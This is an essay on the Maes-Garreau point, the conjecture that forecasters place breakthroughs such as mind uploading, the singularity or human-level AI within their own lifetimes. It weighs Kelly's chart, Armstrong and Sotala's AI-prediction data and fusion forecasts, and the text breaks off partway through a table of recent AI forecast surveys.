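# The Maes-Garreau point: do predictions of technological breakthroughs cluster within the predictor's own lifespan?

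## What the Maes-Garreau point is and where the idea came from

The Maes-Garreau point is the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and editor-at-large of *Wired*, introduced the term in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), a post on his website. He conjectured that people who look forward to a future technology mostly predict that it will arrive within their expected lifetimes. He credited the idea to Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, and to the journalist Joel Garreau.

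### Maes's talk in Linz

Maes presented the original observation in June 1993 at Ars Electronica, a festival of art and technology in Linz, Austria. Some of her colleagues hoped to live on by copying their minds into computers, and had given dates for when this would be possible. Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist under whom she had worked as a postdoctoral researcher, was at the festival and later described her talk, "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", in his book *Flesh and Machines*. He writes that Maes looked for everyone she could find who had publicly made such a prediction, and plotted each person's predicted date with the year that person would turn seventy. The years, in Brooks's words, "matched up for each of them". Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints the passage on its website.

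Hardly any other record of the talk survives. According to Kelly, Maes did not write it up or keep the data, so nobody can now say how many people she plotted, who they were, or how close a predicted date had to be to a seventieth birthday to count as a match. Brooks published his account about nine years after the talk, and he describes a pattern with no exceptions, which is suspiciously neat for any set of forecasts. He was also not a neutral reporter. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a prominent believer in the merging of people with machines, writes in his *Review of Flesh and Machines* (2002) that he is one of the thinkers Brooks disagrees with. Brooks's account may well be accurate, but the idea was founded on one critic's recollection of a chart.

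The festival's own papers confirm the setting. The programme, Ars Electronica's *The 8th Day* (1993), lists Maes among the speakers on a panel of 16 June about "The Desire for Immortality". Larry Yaeger, an artificial-life researcher at Apple Computer, was on the same panel, and the programme quotes him as saying "Just before I die I would like to be able to copy my knowledge", along with the rest of his consciousness, onto a computer. So at least one other panelist had the hope Maes described, though he gave no year for it. The programme gives no titles for the panel's talks. Maes's only contribution to the festival catalogue, Ars Electronica's *Genetic Art*, is *Building Artificial Creatures* (1993), a text about simulated animals that doesn't discuss immortality. Both the talk's title and its result seem to depend on Brooks's account.

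### Uploading, the singularity and human-level AI

Brooks wrote of "downloading" consciousness, now more often called mind uploading. This means copying a person's brain into a computer so that the mind continues there. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, supported the idea. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, he looked forward to the day when people would use nanotechnology to replace their brains entirely and would decide for themselves how long to live.

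Nobody knew how to do this, and Maes's colleagues, as Kelly tells it, were not counting on human engineers to work it out. They expected somebody to build an artificial intelligence more capable than any human, and they expected that machine to develop uploading more or less at once. They called that moment the singularity. In general use the singularity is a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The mathematician Vernor Vinge introduced the term in the 1980s, and Kurzweil, who took it over from him, expects the new era to begin around 2045, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Next Big Thing?*. For someone who reasons as Maes's colleagues did, the practical problem is to stay alive until the singularity, because after it he need not die. ("He" is accurate here. The believers in question were all men, and Maes guessed that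 women feel the wish less because pregnancy and birth already give them a more concrete way of making a copy of themselves.)

Human-level AI, meaning a machine that matches people across cognitive tasks, is a lower bar. Surveys define it differently, which can change the answers. *The Maes-Garreau Law*, by the research group AI Impacts, separates it from uploading and the singularity because such a machine would not by itself save anyone from death. Brooks reports that the colleagues gave dates for uploading, whereas Kelly, introducing the same observation, says they gave dates for the singularity. Swapping those two events may be harmless in the colleagues' case, since their theory has them happening almost together. Confusing human-level AI with uploading would matter more for a forecaster who expects the first and isn't thinking about the second.

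### From Garreau's book to Kelly's law

Maes's observation concerned a single technology. Garreau, a reporter and editor at *The Washington Post*, wrote about a wider range. In *Radical Evolution*, Garreau (2005) described people working on technologies that alter human minds, bodies and offspring, and several futures that might follow. In one, according to Scientific American's review, *The Future of Humankind*, accelerating change produces greater-than-human intelligence before 2030. In another, the Heaven scenario, humanity conquers disease and poverty almost without trying. Garreau did not expect the Heaven scenario himself. He preferred one called Prevail, according to Thompson's *A Prophetic Seer Potentiating Us in the Present*.

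Garreau's contribution to the idea is known only through Kelly, who credits him with noticing the same hope as Maes and extending the observation to other technologies. In Kelly's account, once people can imagine a technology as achievable, they tend to place it in the near future, within their own lifespan. Kelly, who endorsed Garreau's book before publication, quotes no passage for this, so Garreau's half of the name rests on a paraphrase.

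Kelly then turned the two hunches into a definition and a law. He defines the Maes-Garreau point as "the latest possible date a prediction can come true" and still "remain in the ...". He sets the period at n − 1 years, where n is the person's life expectancy. The natural reading is that n counts the years remaining, so someone who in 2007 could expect to live another 30 years had a point 29 years away, in 2036. Kelly states the law as "Most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point."

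The wording of that line matters for testing it. "Favorable" excludes predictions of catastrophe, and "most" could mean anything above half. "Within" sets only a deadline, so a prediction of a breakthrough next year fits the law as well as a prediction of one the year before the forecaster's death.

Kelly admitted that, apart from a chart of singularity predictions he made with a researcher's help, he had not checked many forecasts against the law. He also gave a reason to expect the pattern even among people with no hope of living forever. He argued that change now comes so fast that we cannot picture the world after our own death, and since we forecast what we can picture, our forecasts fall within our own lifetimes. Restatements of the law tend to leave out this explanation, which is separate from the wish to survive. AI Impacts, for example, gives only the wish to avoid death as the reason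 for the pattern.

### Two claims under one name

Kelly's law is broader than the pattern Maes reportedly found. Brooks describes predicted dates that land on a particular birthday, near the end of a normal life. Kelly repeats that story, but his law covers any date before death. Some later writers use the narrower version. AI Impacts presents the law as a tendency to predict exciting technologies toward the end of one's lifetime, and Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who analysed a collection of AI predictions in 2012, also tested that version. Evidence against it may not be evidence against Kelly's law, so the two need separate names. The *within-lifetime claim* is Kelly's, that most favourable predictions fall at any time before the forecaster's expected death. The *end-of-life claim* is that predicted dates cluster close to the forecaster's expected death.

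Two quantities make the difference exact. The *horizon* is the number of years between the date a prediction is made and the date it names. The *gap* is the predicted year minus the forecaster's expected year of death, or, what comes to the same thing,

gap = horizon − years the forecaster can still expect to live.

A negative gap means the predicted breakthrough comes before the predictor's death. The within-lifetime claim requires only that most gaps be negative, while the end-of-life claim also requires them to be small.

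Suppose two people in 2026, one aged 30 and the other 65, both predict a breakthrough in 15 years, in 2041. If the 30-year-old can expect to live to 80, their expected death falls in 2076, which gives a gap of −35 years. If the 65-year-old can expect to live to 84, theirs falls in 2045, which gives a gap of −4. Both forecasts fit the within-lifetime claim, but only the 65-year-old's fits the end-of-life claim, because the 30-year-old would be just 45 when the breakthrough came. For a gap of −4, the 30-year-old would have had to predict 2072, a horizon of 46 years.

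The within-lifetime claim is therefore very easy for young forecasters to satisfy. A 30-year-old can choose any horizon under 50 years, while a 65-year-old has only 19. A group of young optimists could confirm Kelly's law even if thoughts of death had no influence on their forecasts. The end-of-life claim is much stronger. If it were true across all ages, horizons would shrink by nearly a year for every year of the forecaster's age, and a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old looking at the same evidence on the same day would predict dates about three decades apart.

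### When a forecaster can expect to die

Both claims depend on the forecaster's expected year of death, which should be calculated from remaining life expectancy at the age when the forecast was made, rather than from life expectancy at birth. Life expectancy at birth is an average over everybody born, including people who die in infancy or middle age, whom a 65-year-old forecaster has already outlived. Imagine ten people, of whom one dies at 5, one at 45, two at 65, three at 80 and three at 90. Their average age at death is 69, but the six who reach 70 live to 85 on average. Using 69 for a forecaster aged 70 would put the expected death in the past.

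Maes's use of seventy, the biblical three score and ten, as the length of a life has a similar defect. A 68-year-old who predicts uploading in ten years places it eight years past that age, but has a fair chance of living to see it. An analyst who uses life expectancy at birth will also make older forecasters' gaps too large, and will count some of their predictions as falling after death when they fall before it.

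Kelly is also inconsistent about how long people live. For his chart he assumes that everyone lives to 100. For the baby-boom generation he assumes a birth year of about 1950 and a lifespan of about 80 years, but places the generation's Maes-Garreau point at 2040 instead of 2030. Raising the assumed age at death from 70 to 100 gives every forecaster thirty more years, which is enough to move many predicted dates from after the forecaster's death to before it. Life tables cannot fully solve this problem, because if hope does set the date, what matters is how long the forecaster expects to live. Someone who expects medicine to keep him alive until 110 may have a Maes-Garreau point far later than the one an actuary would give him.

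### Three explanations

If predicted dates do tend to fall a little before the deaths of the people who made the predictions, there are three possible explanations. One is that people who want a technology to save them from death come to believe that it will arrive in time. Another is that forecasters name dates a similar distance ahead whatever their age, as the 30-year-old and the 65-year-old did above, so the dates land near death only when the forecaster is old. The third is that the pattern comes from whose forecasts get counted. Maes could plot only people who had predicted uploading in public, and someone who expects it a century after their own death may never bother to make a prediction.

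## The view that hope of escaping death sets the date

Maes thought her colleagues gave the dates they did because they did not want to die. A man of 50 who expects to live to 80 may be counting on mind uploading to save him. If it arrives when he is 79, he may live indefinitely, but two years later it would be too late. Few other hopes for a technology have such a sharp deadline. Someone who wants to see people land on Mars, for example, loses very little if the landing slips by two years. The man therefore has a strong reason to believe that uploading is less than thirty years away. The belief comforts him and may keep him working on the problem, but these practical benefits have no bearing on when uploading will arrive.

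Hope can influence a predicted date only when the evidence allows a range of dates, and for mind uploading that range is wide. Nobody knows how to copy a brain, so a well-informed person could defend a date thirty years away or a hundred and thirty. A forecaster who hopes to escape death can choose an early date without lying, and may not notice that hope influenced the choice.

The hope of escaping death explains only why the predicted date would fall within the forecaster's lifetime, since uploading next year would save a man of 50 just as well as uploading near the end of his life. To explain why the date would fall near the end, the argument also needs a reason to predict a later date. Kelly mentions one in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, where he writes that the technology seemed far away to Maes's colleagues. Engineers who knew the state of the field would have been embarrassed to defend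 a date five years away. A forecaster who hopes to be saved but also needs a plausible date would naturally compromise on the latest one that still saves him.

The view that hope of escaping death sets the date makes predictions that could easily prove false. Forecasters should expect breakthroughs in fewer years as they age. The tendency for forecast dates to fall within the forecaster's lifespan should be strong for technologies that could defeat death, weak for other technologies, and absent among people who have no wish to live forever.

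Some people do reason in public much as this view supposes. *The Transhuman Singularity* (2001), an essay on Kurzweil's website by a 54-year-old, is a close example. It says that many baby boomers "don't really believe that we will have to die", and that with a little luck they may be the first generation with the option of physical immortality. It gives the best chance to people younger than "55 or so", a group that just included the author.

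Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is a less clear case. According to Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, an opinion essay hostile to such beliefs, he has said he assumes his brain will be uploaded and that this will become feasible within his lifetime. He was in his early thirties in 2018, so that allowed about half a century. That year he was also one of 25 people who had signed up with Nectome, a company that proposed to preserve brains for later digitisation, in case he died before uploading was possible. People who trust preservation have much less need for uploading to arrive before they die. If hope of escaping death sets the date, they should accept late dates more readily than other believers in uploading do, and comparing the two groups would be a fair test of that view.

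The wish to live cannot be the whole explanation. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* traces the hope of uploading within several decades to a yearning to transcend death that people have felt in every culture and age. But if nearly everyone has this yearning, it doesn't explain why only a few people predict uploading. Those few must also believe uploading is possible, and they may expect it by a certain date for reasons unrelated to death.

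Maes guessed that women feel the wish for a silicon copy less than men do. If she and the view are both right, women's predicted dates should show little connection with their own life expectancies. Kelly's collection can't be used to test this, since he describes the people in it as "guys". Men's dominance of the audience for this kind of forecast could also explain an all-male group. Garreau describes the readership of *Wired* as 90 percent male, and says he was writing for a broader one. Maes's reasoning about pregnancy also suggests a comparison among men. She allowed that men take part in having children too, only less physically, so fathers might feel the wish a little less than childless men.

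### Garreau's other technologies

Kelly could have got the impression that people place other technologies within their lifespans too from examples like those in *The Future of Human Nature*, Garreau's prologue to *Radical Evolution*. Garreau goes through the powers of comic-book superheroes and finds that most already exist or are being engineered. At Berkeley, for example, the US Army had a prototype exoskeleton that let a soldier carry 180 pounds as if it were 4.4. Once a prototype exists, a forecaster can reasonably expect the finished product within a few decades, regardless of any fear of death.

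The prologue also quotes Brooks, who told the story of Maes's chart, as arguing that "in just 20 years the boundary between fantasy and reality will be rent asunder". Brooks was born at the end of 1954, so he turned seventy just before 2025, twenty years after Garreau's book was published. By Maes's method, he would have counted as another match. Yet he was making fun of people who expected technology to rescue them, and his thesis as Garreau quotes it is not about rescue. When a man of about 50 predicts something in 20 years, the date falls around his seventieth birthday whatever he hopes for.

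The rest of the book is less helpful because it does not link its forecasts to birth dates. James T. Bradley reports in the journal *Zygon* that Garreau drew his scenarios from dozens of interviews and that the Heaven scenario includes "perhaps even immortality". If the technologies keep improving at the pace of computer chips, human life may be unimaginably different before the middle of the century, though Bradley adds that scientists and futurists disagree about what the change will be. In 2005, mid-century was 45 years away, which a 25-year-old interviewee could expect to live to see but most 60-year-olds could not.

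Garreau's extension is hard to explain by the survival motive, because an exoskeleton does not save anybody from dying of old age. If people place exoskeletons within their lifetimes as often as they do uploading, fear of death does not explain the pattern. A defender could reply that people also want to see the future they look forward to, a milder wish with the same deadline. Even then, predictions of uploading should fall within the predictor's lifetime more consistently than predictions of better eyesight.

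### Not being able to picture the world without oneself

Kelly's second explanation, that we forecast only what we can imagine, does not depend on a hope of escaping death. He writes that people used to be unable to imagine their own existence after death, and now they cannot imagine the details of anyone's existence after that point. He calls death a "personal mini-singularity", beyond which life is unknowable.

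Unlike the survival motive, a limit on imagination could account for people who have never thought of uploading. If this explanation is right, the pattern should apply to disasters and dull technologies as much as to welcome ones, so Kelly would not need the word "favorable" in his law.

The weak step in Kelly's argument is the move from fast change to a limit at the predictor's own death. If the world after about 2060 really will be too strange to picture, forecasts by a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old should both stop there. For the limit to fall at each person's own death, the 30-year-old would have to be able to picture the world fifty years ahead while the 65-year-old, with more experience of change, could manage only nineteen. Kelly could answer that we picture the future by imagining ourselves in it, and perhaps some people do. But parents also imagine their grandchildren's lives, and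 demographers routinely project populations to years they will not see. Kelly offers no evidence on how people picture the future.

### Geraci's comparison with religious apocalypse

The robotics and AI books that made uploading popular resemble much older writing about the end of the world. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, identifies three elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalypses: alienation in the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He finds the same elements in popular science, whose writers are frustrated by the limits of the body. According to the summary of his later book, also titled *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), in place of heaven they expect a perfect world of supremely intelligent Mind in which copies of our conscious selves live eternally. The texts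 he compares with Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec include 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra, 1 Corinthians and Revelation, according to Geraci and Robinson.

The comparison between these hopes makes the survival motive more believable, but it is much less informative about dates. 1 Corinthians contains a promise with something like a deadline, since Paul tells his readers that "we shall not all sleep, but we shall all be changed", which suggests that some of them would live to see it. But the dead also rise in the same passage, so a Christian who dies a week too early still receives what was promised. A believer in uploading who dies a week too early loses the chance to survive if nobody has preserved his brain. If anything, he has more reason than the Christian to insist on a date within his own lifetime.

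Ronald Cole-Turner, in *The Singularity and the Rapture*, makes a related comparison with popular American evangelicals such as Hal Lindsey. In *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), Lindsey suggested that the last days might play out within about forty years of the founding of Israel in 1948. He would have been in his late fifties by then, so the forecast fits Kelly's law, but he reached it by counting a biblical generation from Israel's founding rather than from his own birth.

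In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci also identifies a purpose for the salvation themes other than comfort. He observes that the popular authors almost uniformly reject the God of Judaism and Christianity but use the themes to lend their books cultural authority. An author who wants readers to care has reason to promise a date within the readers' lifetimes, which for a book aimed at young people would be well after the author's own death. Geraci and Robinson note, however, that the theologian Noreen Herzfeld found the advocates of a posthuman future at odds with most of what Christianity promises about transcendence.

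### Kelly's chart

Maes had kept no data, so Kelly and a researcher collected all the singularity predictions they could find and plotted them with the forecasters' dates of birth. This is Kelly's only dataset, and he gives no references for the predictions. The chart includes Kurzweil (2045), Minsky (2070), the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2005), Nick Hogard (2001) and the economist Robin Hanson. Three of those dates had already passed when Kelly published.

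Kelly found that in half of the cases, particularly those from the last fifty years, the singularity would come before the forecaster's death, assuming that everyone lives to 100. A few paragraphs later he proposes a law about "most" predictions, although he had found only half, and the share would have been lower had he assumed shorter lives.

Kelly assumes a lifespan of 80 for the baby boomers. Using that figure for the chart would make every expected death twenty years earlier. Any prediction for a year between its author's eightieth and hundredth birthdays would then fall outside the author's lifetime, and none would move inside. Kelly's figure of half is therefore an upper limit. Kurzweil's prediction is one that would fall outside, as the figures for four of the forecasters show. The last two columns give the gap, in years, between the predicted date and the expected death.

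| Forecaster | Born | Date on the chart | Age in that year | Gap with death at 100 | Gap with death at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 1973 | 2004 | 31 | −69 | −49 |
| Yudkowsky | 1979 | 2005 | 26 | −74 | −54 |
| Kurzweil | 1948 | 2045 | 97 | −3 | +17 |
| Minsky | 1927 | 2070 | 143 | +43 | +63 |

Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's predicted dates fall within their lifetimes on any assumption about lifespan, but they are about as far as possible from the pattern Maes reported. A 26-year-old does not need a singularity that year to avoid dying of old age. Only Kurzweil's date would fall just before his death, and only if he lives to 100.

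The dates on the chart may also be wrong. An early critic, who knew some of the people on it, went through it in an online discussion and concluded that the single date was misleading for every one of them. The chart gave 2004 for Bostrom, but he had spread his probability broadly over the 21st century, with a good deal left over for later. Yudkowsky's 2005 was the low end of a range that he subsequently disavowed. He later said he would once have given 2005 to 2020, which was his real guess of about 2008 to 2015 widened at both ends. In other early writing, 2005 was his target, which he thought he had a reasonable chance of reaching with funding of a hundred million dollars a year. It seems odd to count that as a forecast.

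Minsky's entry has the opposite problem. He had also given a range, putting the most likely wait at "5 to 500" years. If Kelly's researcher had used the low end, as he did for Yudkowsky, Minsky would have counted as expecting the singularity within his lifetime (if he lived to 100) instead of 43 years too late. Kurzweil's 2045 is also not quite the right date for testing a hope of survival. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes the event he expects then as a billionfold multiplication of our intelligence by merging with machines. The critic pointed out that Kurzweil's books suggest brain emulation and life extension would be available in the decade before, when he will be in his eighties or just past ninety. So the errors do not all favour Kelly, and they are large enough that correcting them could raise or lower the share.

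The critic also complained that the chart omitted Alan Turing, the statistician I. J. Good, Stephen Hawking, Daniel Dennett, Douglas Hofstadter and Martin Rees. Many such people, the critic said, had predicted superintelligent machines on timescales that ran well past their own deaths. Kelly's search had apparently missed anyone who did not use the word "singularity". Some of these people would have been hard to plot. Turing predicted in 1950 that a machine would do well at his imitation game in about fifty years, when he would have been 88. That is within a lifespan of 100 but not one of 80. But a machine that can hold a conversation is far short of a singularity, so it would be a stretch to treat 2000 as his date for one.

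A participant in the same discussion replied that this was how an inquiry ought to go, with somebody identifying a possible bias and collecting some basic data that make it plausible before others look more carefully. The critic had already suggested a more careful study that would ask living forecasters directly, let them give ranges or probabilities instead of one year, and choose them by some criterion other than having made a striking public prediction. Armstrong and Sotala later worked from much larger databases, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled at the Singularity Institute.

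The reply is right about how research starts, but it overstates what the basic data made plausible. Half of the predictions fell within a 100-year lifetime. That share is not obviously higher than one would expect from forecasters who never considered their own deaths, and Kelly had nothing to compare it with. People can also easily see a match when they are looking for one. Another commenter found the essay disturbing because their own date for uploading was so close to the end of their expected lifespan, but that date was 10 or 20 years after the end, so it doesn't fit Kelly's law.

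### The baby boomers and 2040

Kelly also applied the idea to a whole generation. He reckoned that most baby boomers should be dead by 2040, though his own figures imply 2030. He had seen forecasts that, around 2040, China's economy would overtake that of the United States, the world's population would peak, a desktop computer would match the computing power of a human, and, on the average prediction, the singularity would arrive. He took this as a sign that a society predicts its great changes for around the end of its dominant generation's life.

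Hope of escaping death explains little of this. A boomer gets no extra years from a peak in world population or from the size of the Chinese economy, so the generational version depends on the argument about imagination. An average date for the singularity also obscures how widely the predictions vary. The dates on Kelly's chart run from 2001 to 2070, and some of the people on it were not boomers. If each of them had chosen a date to suit his own lifespan, Yudkowsky's should have been about thirty years later than Kurzweil's, but it was forty years earlier.

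Kelly's theory is also slightly inconsistent here. Under his law, favourable predictions fall before the Maes-Garreau point, but in the passage on the boomers he argues that the official "Future", the far-away utopia, has to lie in unimaginable territory and so should begin after it. If both claims are accepted, a forecast on either side of 2040 would support his theory. Kelly was open about his own interest in the matter. He shared the hope of living past the singularity and then forever, and remarked that if lifespans lengthen, the Maes-Garreau point will move later too.

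The four forecasts have fared differently since. The United Nations' 2024 projections put the population peak in the 2080s, long after nearly all the boomers will have died. China's economy passed that of the United States in the mid-2010s when adjusted for prices in each country, but it remains smaller at market exchange rates. Whether a desktop computer already matches a brain depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power one uses, and the estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Kurzweil still put the singularity at 2045 in a book published this decade.

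## The view that forecasts sit a fixed distance ahead

Forecasters may simply say "about twenty years" at any age, so that their dates fall near their own deaths only once they are old. On this view the date depends only on the year in which they speak:

predicted year = year of forecast + *c*,

where *c* is a constant, usually about twenty.

If this view is right, forecasts made in the same period should have horizons that bunch around *c*. Forecasts made decades apart should also have similar horizons, so the predicted year moves one year later for every year that passes. A forecaster with a settled opinion about the date would instead keep naming the same year while the horizon shrank.

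Bostrom (2014) writes in *Superintelligence* that people in the 1940s often expected human-level AI in about twenty years, and that the expected date has since receded by one year per year.

### Why twenty years

Bostrom calls two decades a "sweet spot" for people who predict radical change, because it is near enough to get attention but leaves time for a string of breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe in detail. Shorter horizons are harder to defend because, he argues, most technologies that will have a big impact in five or ten years are already in limited use, and those that will reshape the world in under fifteen probably exist as laboratory prototypes. A forecaster could therefore honestly conclude that a machine with no prototype is more than ten years away.

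Another reason he suggests is that twenty years may be about as long as a typical forecaster's remaining career, which limits the damage a bold prediction can do to his reputation. Armstrong (2012), in the blog post *AI timeline predictions*, says more bluntly that the forecaster gets credit for addressing the problem and has safely retired by the time the technology fails to appear.

The career incentive does not explain a fixed distance well, though. A 30-year-old who says twenty years will be 50 when the date arrives, with perhaps fifteen more years among colleagues who remember the prediction. A 60-year-old needs a horizon of only five or six years to be safe. If people chose dates to protect their careers, horizons should shrink with age, much as they would if people chose dates in the hope of escaping death. The two motives differ in that the first calls for a date after retirement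 and the second for a date before death, so a 50-year-old who expects to retire at 65 and die at 84 could satisfy both with any horizon from 15 to 34 years. Bostrom's point about attention explains a fixed distance better, since the audience's patience does not depend on the forecaster's age.

A forecaster can also say "twenty years" every year without any motive. Suppose she thinks the decisive discovery has a 3.4 percent chance of happening in any given year, however many years have passed without it. The chance of waiting more than twenty years is then 0.966²⁰, or about one half, so her median date is twenty years away. If nothing happens this year, it will still be twenty years away next year. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes the general point that some reasonable beliefs about the date of AI look the same after time has passed. A receding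 date suggests that the forecaster has learned little in the meantime, but it doesn't show that she is biased.

### The 95 predictions

The main historical evidence comes from Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used a database of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards, including philosophical arguments that machines cannot think. They could interpret 95 of these as giving a date for human-level AI, which they took to mean a machine with cognitive performance comparable to a human's.

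Very few forecasters had given a single year with a probability, so Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year. When a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down. When someone gave a year with a 50 percent probability, he took that year, and for a survey he used the median respondent. He didn't adjust dates that were only for a partial AI or a superintelligent one, reasoning that the list had few of either and about as many of one as the other. He used his judgement on phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range or an end date.

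That judgement can affect the result. If "within forty years" counts as a range, its midpoint is twenty years away, so a vague forecast matches the fixed-distance view. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* raises a similar problem. People who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably don't mean dates fifty years apart, but the midpoint rule can separate them by that much.

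Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34 percent) lay 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39 percent). If the experts had spread their dates evenly over the next fifty years, about 12 would have fallen in any ten-year band, so 21 is a noticeable excess. Armstrong and Sotala call it only "weak evidence" that experts prefer that range. Their caution is justified, because two-thirds of the experts chose some other horizon and predicted dates fifty years apart were common. A follow-up, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), reported a standard deviation of 26 years in the predicted dates, even after excluding those beyond 2100.

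The data also influenced the boundaries of the band. Armstrong begins his post with a stereotype of 20 to 30 years, finds that the histogram doesn't quite fit it, and remarks that 15 to 25 would have fitted. The paper tests the theory that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. A band adjusted to fit the histogram will naturally contain many of the predictions. Some of the excess may also come from rounding, since people say "twenty years" or "twenty-five" far more readily than "thirteen". The experts' smaller bump at fifty years looks like the same habit.

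Protecting a research career is unlikely to be the main reason forecasters chose the band, because non-experts chose it at least as often as experts did. The non-experts were journalists, writers and amateurs, who had much less standing in AI research to lose. Armstrong and Sotala took the similarity as a hint that both groups arrive at their dates by similar psychological procedures.

### Predictions that had already failed

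Armstrong and Sotala also looked at the 15 predictions that had failed because their dates had passed. Most were made before the "AI winter" of the eighties and nineties, when enthusiasm and funding declined. The horizons of the failed predictions were distributed much like those of the rest, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that recent predictions might well suffer from the same errors.

AI Impacts objects that short predictions are over-represented among failed ones because they fail sooner. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed: all three ten-year ones, two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Half the failures are ten-year predictions, compared with a third of the whole set, even though the mix of horizons never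 changed. For the failures to look like the whole set, later forecasters would have to favour shorter horizons than earlier ones did. The resemblance that Armstrong and Sotala found therefore suggests, if anything, that horizons had changed.

Directly comparing old predictions with new ones avoids this problem. AI Impacts did this after cleaning up the dataset. It removed duplicates, survey results originally recorded as single predictions, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general AI or came from a biased search. It also added a few missing predictions. These changes reduced the dataset from 95 predictions to 65, but the median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030.

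In the cleaned data, the correlation between the year of a prediction and its horizon was only 0.13. The share of forecasters who expected AI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points between those predicting before 2000 and those predicting after. Both results are consistent with a fixed distance. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so horizons had little time to change.

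The distance was also longer than twenty years. AI Impacts recorded the earliest year by which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not, and the median horizon was 30 years. This measure can overstate how long people expect to wait, because someone who privately expects AI by 2020 but has only agreed in public that it will exist by 2060 is recorded as predicting 2060.

The six statements from before 1980 all had horizons below the 30-year median, which would happen by chance with probability (1/2)⁶, or 1.6 percent. So the early forecasters who went on record were probably more optimistic than later ones, and the distance to the predicted date grew. Some of that growth may come from a change in how sceptics expressed themselves. Armstrong found no dated prediction from before the 1990s with a horizon over fifty years, but noted that early doubters tended to call AI impossible,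 which left no date to plot, while later doubters were more likely to say "in a century or two".

One reader of the post redrew the graph with equal scales and suggested that the early predictions converged on the year 2000 rather than on any particular horizon. If so, horizons would have shortened as 2000 approached. Another reader warned that clusters picked out of so few points were unlikely to be reliable.

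A survey from the same period gives a less optimistic picture than the six statements. In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie published the answers of 63 respondents, whose median forecast was fifty years. AI Impacts compares this with ten surveys made since 2005, whose medians commonly lie between twenty and forty years. Michie's form apparently offered no choice between twenty and fifty years, so a respondent who expected AI in thirty years had to pick something else. The median therefore shows little more than that at least half of the respondents did not expect AI within twenty years. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole field always predicted twenty years.

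### Fusion power

Nuclear fusion is the best-known case of a technology that seems to stay the same distance away, usually thirty years in the joke about it. In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) collected statements from 45 publications dated 1985 to 2022 and recorded how far off each one placed a demonstration or commercial plant. They concluded that the predicted wait was 19.3 years three decades earlier, then rose to 28.3, dipped to 27.8, and had fallen to 17.8 by the time of the paper.

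Those four numbers match points on the curve fitted to the estimates for a demonstration plant. A straight-line trend was not statistically significant for either kind of plant (*p* = 0.21 for demonstration and 0.17 for commercial). A curve that rises and then falls fitted better (*p* = 0.017 and 0.004), and for commercial fusion the estimated wait peaked at 53 years in 2001. If that is right, neither a constant distance nor steady progress describes fusion forecasts very well.

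The data are too thin to justify the decimal places. The table has only one estimate for a demonstration plant from before 2000, so the figure of 19.3 depends heavily on a single remark from 1989. About a dozen of the entries just repeat the joke. One entry, counted as a prediction of fifty years, is a book written to dispel the notion that fusion is always fifty years away. Takeda and colleagues defend counting such entries by arguing that writers choose which version of the joke to quote, and that the choice reflects how they feel. If so, writers have become more optimistic, because they mostly quoted fifty years until about 2011 and thirty from 2018. But most of these entries are in the commercial series, where they reflect the joke more than anyone's forecast.

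In *Fusion power's future*, a letter in Physics Today, a physicist with sixty years in the field suggests another rule. He recalls that the reactor was predicted to be ten years away when the research programmes were ten years old, and thirty years away when they were thirty. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, supports a similar pattern. It starts by treating every possible yearly chance of success as equally likely. After *n* years without success, it gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) that the next *m* years will fail too. That equals one half when *m* = *n* + 1, so the median wait is always about as long as the wait so far. For programmes that began around 1950, the rule gives a median wait of roughly fifty years in 2001, close to the fitted peak, but more than seventy today, a forecast hardly anyone in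 the field would make.

Current estimates vary. According to Heise's *Nuclear fusion*, German energy experts from three national academies expect the first plant in twenty years at the earliest, and most of them regard the 10 to 15 years promised by some start-ups as unrealistic. Takeda, who reads the recent fall as progress, is also chief strategist of a fusion start-up. He repeated his findings in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away?*, a title that shortens the joke's interval further. According to the physicist's letter, people used to make the same thirty-year joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use.

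### Forecasts of human-level AI in 2026

Since Armstrong and Sotala's study, large surveys and forecasting websites have asked many people, on known dates, about human-level AI, which makes horizons easier to compare. The table gives medians from several of them. Bostrom reported the 2012–13 surveys. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts. Superforecasters are people with strong records in predicting political events.

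| Forecasters | Date of forecast | What they were dating | Median | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in Bostrom's combined surveys | 2012–13 | Machine that can do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 | about 27 |
| Metaculus | 2020 | Four-part test that includes robotics | about 2070 | 50 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | Machines better and cheaper than humans at every task | about 2059 | 37 |
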